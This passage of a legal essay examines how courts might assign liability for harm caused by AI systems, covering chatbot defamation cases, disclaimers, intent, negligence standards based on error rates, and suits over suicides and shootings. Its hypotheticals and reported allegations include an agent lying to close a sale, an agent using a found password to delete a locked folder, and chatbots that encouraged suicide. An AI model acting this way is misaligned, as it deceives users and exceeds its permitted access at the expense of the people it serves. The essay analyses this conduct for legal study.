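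In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. Fred Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation, and Riehl knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters's claim survived a motion to dismiss, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes, but failed after the parties had gathered evidence. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent reasons: a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had not proved damage, having admitted that he suffered none.

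Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would make things up. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's reply that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took". Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, but he had none. He also did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to avoid such errors as industry-leading.

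Under the human-equivalent test, the fault would lie in the chatbot's conduct rather than the developer's procedures. A research assistant who summarized a lawsuit she had not read and invented an accusation of embezzlement would be at least careless, and her employer would be liable however careful it had been. Walters would still have lost, because Riehl did not believe the answer and it did Walters no harm. But suppose a chatbot falsely told a landlord that a prospective tenant was a convicted arsonist, and the tenant lost the apartment. As a private person, she could prove negligence under the test without evidence about the developer's procedures. Under the approach in *Walters*, she would need an expert to explain what the developer should have done differently.

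That may be hard to prove against a leading company. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to learn much from, but he points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard a court would judge it by.

More recent rulings suggest that a complaint to the company can help show that it had the required knowledge. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault and a false report that he had shot a man. He had complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot in 2023, and had written to the company's legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

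When a public figure sues a company for defamation, actual malice has to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication, not just to the company as a whole. The judge thought it possible that the people who policed Google's AI had received Starbuck's letters, realized that the system was defaming him and done nothing. She did not decide whether this had happened, because a complaint in Delaware only has to describe a possible claim.

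For the same reason, she accepted for the moment that a Google AI tool might have been right when it "admitted" to a deliberate bias against Starbuck and to giving 2,843,917 users false information about him. These statements would be poor evidence at a trial, since Starbuck's case is that Google's AI makes things up. The ruling also does not establish that AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed this for the purposes of its motion.

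A federal judge in Illinois allowed part of a similar suit to proceed in September 2026. James Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them.

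A letter about one false accusation does not prove that the company knew about the next, which may be completely different. But a company that knows its system keeps inventing crimes about a particular person starts to look reckless if it lets the system keep answering questions about that person with no extra safeguard. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) predicts that courts will probably take this view. An employer would be in a similar position if it learned that a clerk was spreading lies about a customer and let the clerk carry on. This approach does little for someone who loses a job or an apartment because of the first false answer, before there was anything to complain about.

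### Whether a disclaimer would help

Companies also point to their warnings that AI makes mistakes. In a misrepresentation case, a warning may suggest that the customer should not have relied on the answer. In a defamation case, it may suggest that readers would not have taken the answer as fact, or that the company was trying to be careful. *Walters* is the most favorable ruling for companies on this point, but Riehl had seen the warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. Google has made a similar argument about ordinary users in Keene's case, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In Starbuck's case, the judge declined to consider the warnings until there was evidence of what they said and who had seen them.

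The German courts were less receptive. The Hamm court found that many people trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. It added that the practice would probably not have installed a chatbot if it had expected patients to distrust it. The Munich court accepted that users might check a summary by following its links, but held that this did not excuse the false statement. It compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, and noted that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them.

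A disclaimer can protect a company from liability for what its employee says. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an English bank told an advertising agency that one of the bank's customers was financially sound, but gave the reference "without responsibility". The customer failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a bank could be liable for a careless reference but that the disclaimer protected this one. English law has since become stricter about disclaimers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a disclaimer did not protect surveyors who had carelessly valued a modest house, because it was unreasonable to use one against an ordinary buyer who relied on their work.

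Small print under a chat window is usually more like the surveyors' disclaimer than the bank's. The bank was doing a favor for another business, which could easily understand that the bank was refusing responsibility. A shop installs a chatbot because it wants customers to use the answers. If its clerks wore badges reading "I may be wrong", a court would probably still find it reasonable for a customer to believe what they said about refunds.

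A warning is even less useful to a person who makes a defamatory accusation. Walters called OpenAI the high-tech equivalent of a "neighborhood gossip" who admits not knowing whether a story is true and tells it anyway, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). A gossip who admits this is usually still liable, and serious doubts about a story can be evidence of recklessness. But the court in *Walters* counted OpenAI's warnings in the company's favor. The difference has some basis, because a general warning about a system does not show that anyone doubted a particular answer. Still, the warning does not help the tenant if the landlord believes the chatbot and turns her away.

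## Judging fault in a machine

If a court had applied the human-equivalent test to Mark Walters's claim, it could have ignored OpenAI's procedures, but it would have had to decide whether ChatGPT had been careless. Other claims would require a court to find intent, although a system like ChatGPT may have no mental states.

### Intent

Suppose a shop that sells used bicycle parts has an AI agent answer its customers. A customer asks whether a brake has passed inspection, the agent says it has, and the brake fails on a hill. The agent may have confused two part numbers. Or its log may show that it read the failed inspection report, drafted an honest reply, and then replaced it with a false one because the honest reply would lose the sale. The customer read the same words in both cases, but an employee would be careless in the first and liable for fraud in the second.

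Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, doubt that today's AI systems have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that a company could escape any rule that depends on intention by using software instead of people. They would apply to AI two methods that courts already use when they cannot tell what someone was thinking. A court can ascribe an intention to someone regardless of their actual thoughts, or it can apply an objective standard, which compares their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, they would require reasonable care from the people who design and run the program.

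The second rule is stricter for machines than for people. A senator who sues a journalist for defamation has to prove actual malice, but one who sues over a chatbot's answer would only have to prove carelessness. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference on the grounds that a program, unlike a person, has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how threatening his words were, because people who fear misjudging what is legal may keep silent.

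If Google were liable for every careless error its AI made about a politician, it might stop summarizing news about politicians, and readers would lose the accurate summaries too. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interests do not change the standard, because a speaker who defames a public figure with actual malice is liable even if people want to hear the story. They are right about deliberate lies, but the actual malice rule also benefits readers by letting newspapers print stories that might contain honest mistakes.

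Their presumption about foreseeable consequences also goes further than the law they draw it from. A result that was foreseeable but not substantially certain normally falls under negligence. If a court presumed that the camping shop's chatbot intended every foreseeable result of its advice about the grill, it would have to treat the chatbot as if it had poisoned someone on purpose, when a human assistant who gave the same advice would only have been careless.

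Ramakrishnan thinks the doubts about machine intention are unfounded. He argues that an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the legally relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. He gives the example of a model that hires a hitman. On this view, the bicycle shop's agent committed the equivalent of fraud if it used the false statement as a means of making the sale. A court could check this by considering whether the agent would have told the truth if the truth had sold the brake. Merely confusing two part numbers would not be the equivalent of fraud, because the mistake served no goal.

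This approach is more convincing than a general presumption, at least for agents that make plans, because it preserves the difference between a mistake and a fraud. It is less useful for a chatbot that produces a single false sentence without a visible plan. It also requires evidence of intent, and the customer has only the agent's reply, while the company has the log. The test therefore helps victims less when a claim depends on intent. The presumption about mental states in Rhode Island's H 8052 would reduce this problem.

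In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They apply this approach to wrongful death claims against a chatbot company. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates an entity's legal status from how the law attributes intent. A court could therefore find that an AI agent acted intentionally without giving it any rights.

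In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose three features that a court could observe from outside. An AI's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict results for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. In the case of the agent that found a password and deleted the architect's locked folder, its repeated attempts to open the folder would suggest intent, and a line in its plan noting that the files were someone's backups would suggest foresight. A missing requirement to ask before deleting anything would suggest a lack of care.

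The exercise is meant to trace fault back to people. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and it launches other AI agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request was lawful and general, so it proves little by itself. Mukherjee and Chang would graph how the user, the companies and the AI agents affected one another, then use the graph to divide responsibility among the humans and companies.

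The safety feature is the least like its human counterpart. An employee shows care through what she does, whereas a developer builds an agent's safeguards. An agent with poor safeguards may happen to do what a careful temp would have done, and one with good safeguards may still delete the wrong folder. The quality of the safeguards is therefore better evidence of whether the developer was careless than of how a person in the agent's place would have behaved.

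### One mistake or the error rate

Negligence does not require a guilty state of mind, so it should be easier to find in a machine. But a court could look for it in two ways. It could examine the act that caused the injury and decide whether a careful person would have done the same, or it could compare how often the machine and careful people make mistakes.

Suppose doctors miss 40 tumors in every 1,000 scans, while an AI system misses 20. Any competent doctor would have caught 5 of those 20, because they were large and only the software had trouble recognizing them. If the court judges each miss separately, those 5 patients receive compensation and the other 15 do not. No patient receives compensation if the court judges the overall error rate, because the system misses half as many tumors as doctors do.

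In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes a standard based on injury rates. He thinks that comparing an AI with reasonable people sets too low a bar where AI can do better, and that there are often too few similar AI systems to compare it with. He would therefore consider an AI negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all humans and machines doing the same activity.

The baseline would become stricter as AI spread. If doctors read 90 percent of scans and the AI reads 10 percent, together they miss 38 tumors per 1,000. If the shares are reversed, they miss 22. A new system that missed 30 would pass at first and fail later, even if its performance stayed the same. Diamantis argues that this would encourage companies to release every system that makes people safer overall, and no others.

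In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the interviewer asked whether there would be no liability even if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone. Diamantis said there would be none, provided the system caused fewer accidents than the baseline.

Liability also changes abruptly at the baseline. Suppose each missed tumor causes $200,000 of harm and the baseline is 38 misses per 1,000. A developer whose system misses 37 owes nothing, while one whose system misses 39 owes $7.8 million, including compensation to patients whose tumors no doctor could have seen.

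Judging each act gives the developer a better reason to fix the five obvious mistakes. Suppose a doctor could check each of the AI's scans for $30. Checking 1,000 scans would cost $30,000 and prevent $1 million of harm. A developer that has to compensate the five patients would pay for the checks. Under the rate-based standard, its system already passes, so the checks would save it no money until better systems lowered the baseline below 20.

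Judging each act could, however, create liability that delays a safer AI, an outcome Diamantis wants to avoid. Suppose all of the doctors' 40 misses were excusable and no cheap check existed. A hospital would then owe its patients nothing if it used doctors, but someone would owe $1 million per 1,000 scans if it used the AI, even though the AI would spare 20 patients a missed tumor. The hospital might still choose the AI if patients or insurers would pay enough for the better results.

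Part of the disagreement is about what "reasonable" means. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) describes a continuing debate over whether the reasonable person standard reflects how people behave, how they should behave, or a mixture. Diamantis's baseline is actual performance. A court that condemns the five obvious misses relies instead on what a competent doctor should see, however good the average is. Rane, in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, would likewise apply to AI the question American courts often ask about people, what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances.

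Abbott uses both methods. Courts would use the error rate to choose the liability rule and the act to decide the case. If Tesla proved that its cars could be expected to cause one death every 200 million miles, a court would judge each accident by the negligence standard. If victims then showed that the cars caused one every 50 million miles, Tesla would again be strictly liable. He admits that this gives manufacturers a reason to exaggerate their products' safety, but expects opposing lawyers to challenge the figures.

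MacCarthy's rule for self-driving cars makes a manufacturer pay if a reasonable human driver would have avoided the accident. The rule does not use the error rate. Brookings also describes a stricter test from law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who considers a car's performance unreasonable if either a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better in the same circumstances.

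The scans show how much these ideas differ. Suppose a rival AI would have caught the five obvious tumors and eight of the other 15.

| Rule | Patients compensated, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Diamantis | None |
| MacCarthy's rule for cars | 5 |
| Abbott, once the developer proves that the system is safer than doctors | 5 |
| Smith | 13 |
| Strict liability for every missed tumor | 20 |

Waymo's driverless taxis show why the method matters. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If those drivers had 100 such crashes over a given distance, Waymo's cars would have 18. Waymo would owe nothing to anyone hurt in those 18 crashes under Diamantis's standard, while a court would examine each crash individually under MacCarthy's.

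Waymo's figure cannot be used to decide those cases, because it counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. A human driver may have hit a stationary taxi, or the taxi may have done something no careful driver would do. The figure also depends on which crashes are counted, and the earlier figure of 94 percent was for serious injuries only. Anyone writing a rate-based rule would have to decide how to compare a system that causes fewer deaths with one that causes fewer broken arms.

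Lawmakers have mostly left these questions open. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* reported in May 2026 that some courts had imposed strict liability, but legislatures had adopted neither that nor a "reasonable computer driver" standard. Tennessee, however, has made the comparison with a driver easier. Its law treats the automated system as the vehicle's driver when a court decides whether the owner is liable, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable When AI Takes the Wheel?*.

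### When machines set the standard

Abbott expects that people will eventually be judged by what a reasonable computer would have done, and he would make that change once machines are safer than people and practical to use. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 miles per hour. The driver brakes as fast as a reasonable person could but still hits her. If a self-driving car of the same model would have stopped in 100 feet, the driver would be liable under that standard.

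Courts already hold some people to a standard they cannot meet, so this rule has precedent even if it seems harsh. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to judge a man by his own limited intelligence, and a driver with slow reflexes must drive as safely as everyone else. Abbott would treat an ordinary driver the same way once machines had made ordinary driving comparatively dangerous. He would make exceptions where no suitable machine existed, where the defendant could not obtain or afford one, or where there was another strong reason to use a person, such as a regulation requiring one.

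Abbott rejects a simpler rule, under which people would be careless if they drove themselves when a safer machine was available. His reason is that a machine that is safer overall may be worse at particular tasks. Suppose self-driving cars are generally ten times safer than people but only half as safe on ice. Under the simpler rule, a woman who skids on black ice despite driving carefully would be liable because she should have used the machine. Under Abbott's rule she probably wouldn't be liable, since the machine would probably have skidded too.

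Machines would then have to meet the same standard. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, a court could consider how quickly a self-driving Volvo would have stopped. The test would no longer compare the machine with a person. The company would have to show that its machine was as careful as other machines, and a victim could recover damages even when no person could have avoided the accident.

Ramakrishnan points out a problem that could arise well before then. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness. The model makes a mistake, and the injured patient sues the developer. If the court compares the model's error rate with that of competent doctors, it is comparing the model with itself, so the model cannot be worse than the standard, however bad it is. The patient would have to sue her doctor for negligence, but using the model everyone else uses would probably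 look reasonable.

Diamantis's combined baseline has the same problem. If every doctor relies on a model that misses 20 tumors per 1,000 scans, the baseline is also 20, so the model meets it even if its developer could cheaply halve that number.

Judging the act avoids some of the circularity, because a court could ask expert witnesses what a competent doctor would have seen without the model. That works while enough doctors still read scans themselves, but if the skill disappears, the witnesses will be describing past practice. A court could also decide that the whole profession is careless. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors liable for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test patients of her age. The judges relied on the test being cheap and harmless. But a court that applied the same reasoning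 to a model would be judging whether its developer should have improved it, and would no longer need to compare the model with an imagined doctor.

### Systems that do many jobs

Ramakrishnan also objects that general-purpose systems often have no obvious human counterpart. He imagines an AI assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, burning it down. He also imagines that someone asks a coding agent to build a replacement for a banned video site, and the agent fills the new site with illegal pornography it has generated. He sees no natural group of people whose error rate would provide a standard for either system.

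Comparing the system with other AI systems would not solve the problem either. A court would have to decide whether to include only models with the same architecture, only those using the same amount of computing power, or only those doing the same kind of work. It would also have to decide whether to compare the models themselves or the complete agents that other companies build around them. Ramakrishnan thinks there is often no principled way to choose.

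This objection is strong against comparing error rates but weaker against judging acts. A court can decide that a careful house-sitter would not leave a pan of oil on a hot stove, or that a careful web developer would not publish invented pornography, without statistics on how often people in those jobs make such mistakes. It can compare the system with a person doing the task that went wrong. The comparison fails only for tasks that no person could do, such as adjusting the electricity supply to 40,000 homes several times a second.

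Even when the task is familiar, the court has to decide what the imagined person knew. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model wrongly identifies a mushroom as edible when a user asks about it. If the model made up the answer, it resembles a careless professional. If it took the answer from a database its developer had attached, a reasonable person in its place might have trusted the database. The user is equally ill in both cases, and Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability should depend on where the model got its answer.

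This result would be absurd if the victim could sue only under this test. A shop assistant who reads out an error in the company's safety manual may not be careless, but the customer can still sue the company over the manual. Likewise, the mushroom eater could argue that the developer chose the database carelessly.

A similar difficulty arises when chatbots don't share memory. Suppose a user shows signs of being suicidal while talking to one of a developer's chatbots. A week later, the user asks a second chatbot on the same website for the heights of nearby tall buildings, and it answers. The first chatbot had stored the warning signs, but the second never received them. If the court imagines a separate person for each chatbot, the second person did nothing obviously wrong. Ramakrishnan considers it strained to treat all the chatbots as one agent, and points out that the developer could and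 should have monitored for such signs whichever chatbot the user chose.

Hospitals have the same problem with human staff. If a night nurse learns that a patient is allergic to a drug and nobody tells the morning nurse, the morning nurse may be blameless when she gives the patient that drug. The patient would sue over the night nurse's failure to pass on the information or the hospital's poor system for sharing it. The human comparison shows why the conduct of the last person involved is sometimes the wrong thing to judge, but it does not excuse the hospital.

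### Friend, layperson or professional

The court also has to choose the imagined person's role. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest feels tight, and it tells him he probably has indigestion. He goes to bed and has a heart attack. A friend who said the same thing would seldom be liable, since people do not usually expect professional care in casual conversation. A reasonable health line worker would know that chest pain can be an emergency and would tell him to call for help. A doctor would also ask about his breathing, his medical history and any pain in his arm or jaw.

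MacCarthy would hold a chatbot that does professional work to the same standard as a human professional. Ayres and Balkin would require the highest level of care from a company whose system does the work of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must put a client's interests first. They reason that people generally should not be able to reduce their duties by substituting a machine.

These rules leave open the case of a chatbot that a company advertises as a companion. The company could argue that the chatbot should be held to the standard of a friend, since that is what it offered. But tort law expects people to use the knowledge they have. A retired heart surgeon who hears about the chest pain over dinner cannot safely act as if they knew no more than the other guests. A chatbot that can explain the symptoms of a heart attack in detail is in a similar position, though it "knows" them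 in a weaker sense, because it may retrieve the information in one conversation and fail to in the next.

The choice of standard should probably depend on what the system did in the conversation. If it only told the man to call an ambulance, it would meet all three standards. If it assessed his symptoms and told him he was safe to sleep, it did a doctor's job, so the natural comparison is with a doctor. On this approach, ChatGPT would be held to a professional standard for the schedule it allegedly gave Bowen Wan for reducing her epilepsy drug, even if it never claimed to be a doctor. Companies would then have a reason to make their chatbots give less specific advice, which would protect some users but leave others without useful advice.

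### How jurors assign blame

In the United States, juries would decide many of these cases. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how 199 American adults recruited online divided blame for harm involving AI. Each participant read short descriptions of two of four incidents: an AI system deleted business data from a shared server, a cloned voice helped to fake a kidnapping, an AI drew up a harmful weight-loss plan, and an AI leaked a manuscript.

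The participants first divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and had the participants divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, the participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money and could revise them.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI at least once. They blamed it much more often for the deleted data than for the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". The architect would make much the same complaint about her folder. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the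 AI. Jurors may therefore be able to judge a machine's conduct without first agreeing about its mental states.

In the second round, participants could no longer assign blame to the AI. Three of them had previously assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another spread it roughly in proportion, which raised the victim's share to 12 percent. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss would be entitled to $90,000 under the first participant's figures and $75,000 under the third's.

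Participants blamed the AI in 97 judgments, and in 73 percent of these they moved at least some of that blame to the victim or the user. Much of this shift came from participants who kept everyone else's shares in proportion. The victim or user received more than a proportional share in 27 percent of the judgments the researchers could compare.

When an employee causes harm, the law makes the employer answer for the employee's share of the fault as well as its own, however the jury divides it between them. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the full 64 percent. A court applying the human-equivalent test could likewise add the AI's share to the company's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead letting victims collect the full amount they are owed from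 any careless user or deployer. That would help when jurors shift blame to a user with no money, but not when they shift it to the victim.

The experiment is a limited guide to real trials. Participants read a paragraph about each accident, heard no witnesses and did not deliberate together. None of them judged a human who had done the same thing as the AI.

Earlier studies comparing how people blame humans and machines reached different results, according to Nguyen and colleagues' summary. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated system less. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. In a third experiment, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally. It is therefore hard to predict whether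 jurors instructed to imagine a careful employee in the machine's place would treat the company more harshly or more leniently than if a real employee had caused the harm.

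## Negligent design: judging the company instead of the machine

A court can look for fault in the company that made a machine instead of in the machine itself. Most injury suits against AI companies take this approach. The victim claims that the company failed to take reasonable care in training, testing, releasing or monitoring its system, and the court compares the company's conduct with that of a careful company.

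The customer who followed the chatbot's advice about the charcoal grill could look for a mistake at each stage. The developer may have trained the model on camping forums without removing dangerous tips. The software firm may have tested it on questions about prices but never on questions about fire. The shop may have launched it after a trial run produced bad advice about stoves, or ignored an earlier customer who reported the same answer. He needs to prove only that one of these mistakes happened and that it led to his injury. He loses if every company was careful, no matter how bad the advice was.

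Negligent design is a maker's failure to take reasonable care in designing what it releases. A chatbot's developers choose the training data, the kinds of answer they reward, the topics they block and when a conversation should stop, although nobody writes its individual answers in advance. A court can examine those choices much as it would examine where a carmaker placed a fuel tank.

### Two tests for a defective design

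Victims often add a claim for a design defect, which is a design feature that makes a product unreasonably dangerous in law. This claim is available only if the court treats the AI system as a product, a question many courts have yet to decide. American courts use two tests for design defects.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. A jury doesn't need an expert to decide that a ladder should hold the person standing on it. For a chatbot, this test can come close to the human-equivalent test. Few users know how a language model works, so they may expect a chatbot that talks like a person to behave roughly as a decent person would.

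The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In many states, the victim has to identify a reasonable alternative design, a safer version the company could have released at an acceptable cost. Suppose a chatbot could hand a conversation to a human crisis line when it shows repeated signs of suicidal intent. The feature would cost $5 million a year, including the annoyance to users it interrupted by mistake. If it would prevent $20 million of harm a year, the design without it is probably defective. If it would prevent only $2 million, the victim has to find a better alternative. The test is close to Learned Hand's formula for carelessness, but the court applies it to the product instead of the people who designed it.

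In California, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) lets victims use either test. Once a victim proves that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. An AI company could argue that a language model is too complicated for people to judge this way, and a victim could reply that everyone has experience with conversation. Florida's Supreme Court refused in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) to make victims prove an alternative design. The difference matters because many of the current suits are in these two states.

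### Hiring, training and supervision

Employers can also be directly liable for negligent hiring, training or supervision. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), the company running a Minnesota apartment building hired a manager with a conviction for armed robbery without properly checking his background, and gave him a passkey. He used it to enter a tenant's home and rape her. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the company's liability for negligent hiring. The tenant did not have to show that the rape was within the scope of the manager's employment, because her claim concerned the company's own decision to hire him.

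Each of these claims has a counterpart for AI. A shop that installs a chatbot without checking its test results resembles an employer that hires without checking references. A developer that rewards confident answers over accurate ones has trained its system badly, and one that ignores reports of dangerous answers has failed to supervise it. These claims could also cover an agent that abandons its task to defraud a stranger, a case where *respondeat superior* would be hard to apply.

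However, the existing rules on hiring and supervision do not fully apply to AI systems. Many states require the employee to have committed a tort, and an AI system cannot commit one. A claim for negligent design avoids this problem because it requires only carelessness by the company and an injury that the law protects against.

A developer also has far more control over its model than an employer has over an employee. It can put the same model through thousands of simulated emergencies before release and change how every copy responds. No employer could do this with a new receptionist, so reasonable care should probably require more checking from a developer than from an employer.

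### Suits over suicides and a killing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, claiming both negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from seeking support from his family. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the strict liability claim relies on the expectations of an ordinary customer. The parents want compensation and quarterly audits of OpenAI by an independent monitor.

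Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's decisions. It alleges that the company cut safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to a week so it could release the model before a rival's announcement. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use. Neither side's statements are court findings.

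The human-equivalent test would ask different questions about the same allegations.

| Allegation in *Raine* | Question about the company | Question about a human counselor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortened its safety tests | Would a careful developer have tested for longer, and would that have revealed the problem? | None, because only the counselor's conduct matters |
| The system flagged messages but the conversations continued | Could OpenAI have stopped them or brought in a person at reasonable cost? | Would a counselor who read the messages have had to intervene? |
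| The model agreed with users and encouraged them to confide in it | Was there a safer way to train it? | Would a counselor have encouraged a boy to confide in them instead of his parents? |

The counselor's duty depends on which kind of counselor the court imagines. A psychotherapist has to take reasonable care of a suicidal patient. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that church counselors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide or refer him to a psychiatrist. If a court compared ChatGPT with a therapist, ChatGPT's failure to get help might be enough for liability. If the court compared it with a pastor or a friend, Adam's parents would have to show that ChatGPT had done something to make matters worse.

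Even a friend could face serious legal consequences for encouraging suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide. In another suit against OpenAI, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allegedly told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and it replied that he "did good". A court could condemn that reply whether it compared ChatGPT to a therapist or to a friend.

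Judging the company avoids having to choose a counselor for comparison, but it requires more complicated evidence. Adam's parents would have to show what safeguards a careful developer would have used and that those safeguards would probably have saved him. Causation is hard to prove under the human-equivalent test too, because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, with exceptions for some special relationships and some kinds of wrongdoing.

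National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated 12 of the suits in February 2026, which lets one judge manage them but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion for coordination described eight suits, five of them over deaths. Four of the eight included a claim of negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. If the statute forbids people from encouraging a suicide, for example, a court may have to decide whether a company breaks it when only its chatbot did the encouraging. That is close to the human-equivalent question, even though the suit is formally about the company's negligence.

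More families have sued since. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded that life was suffering and death was freedom. The group also filed two suits for adults who say months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic.

An injured outsider may have a claim too. In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate sued OpenAI, and her estate brought a separate suit in state court. The suits allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him that he was a warrior with a "divine purpose". The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop his estate's suit. That ruling did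 not establish that ChatGPT contributed to either death.

California's well-known rule for therapists in such cases comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. If a court compared ChatGPT with a therapist, Adams's estate could argue that ChatGPT should have alerted someone. But much would depend on whether her son had said anything that suggested he might attack her, since a belief that one's mother is a spy is a sign of illness but not always a threat.

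A company's position is much harder to defend when the person in danger has complained to it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it first heard about the situation the day before she sued and suspended his account that day, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. The order protected her while the case continued but did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

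### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University in April 2025. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI a year later. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and about when and where he would find the most people on campus. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. A survivor filed another federal suit in August, against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

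Joshi claims negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a man it knew was drunk, who then shot his former girlfriend. Liability depended on the clerk's knowledge, since selling a rifle to a sober customer was legal.

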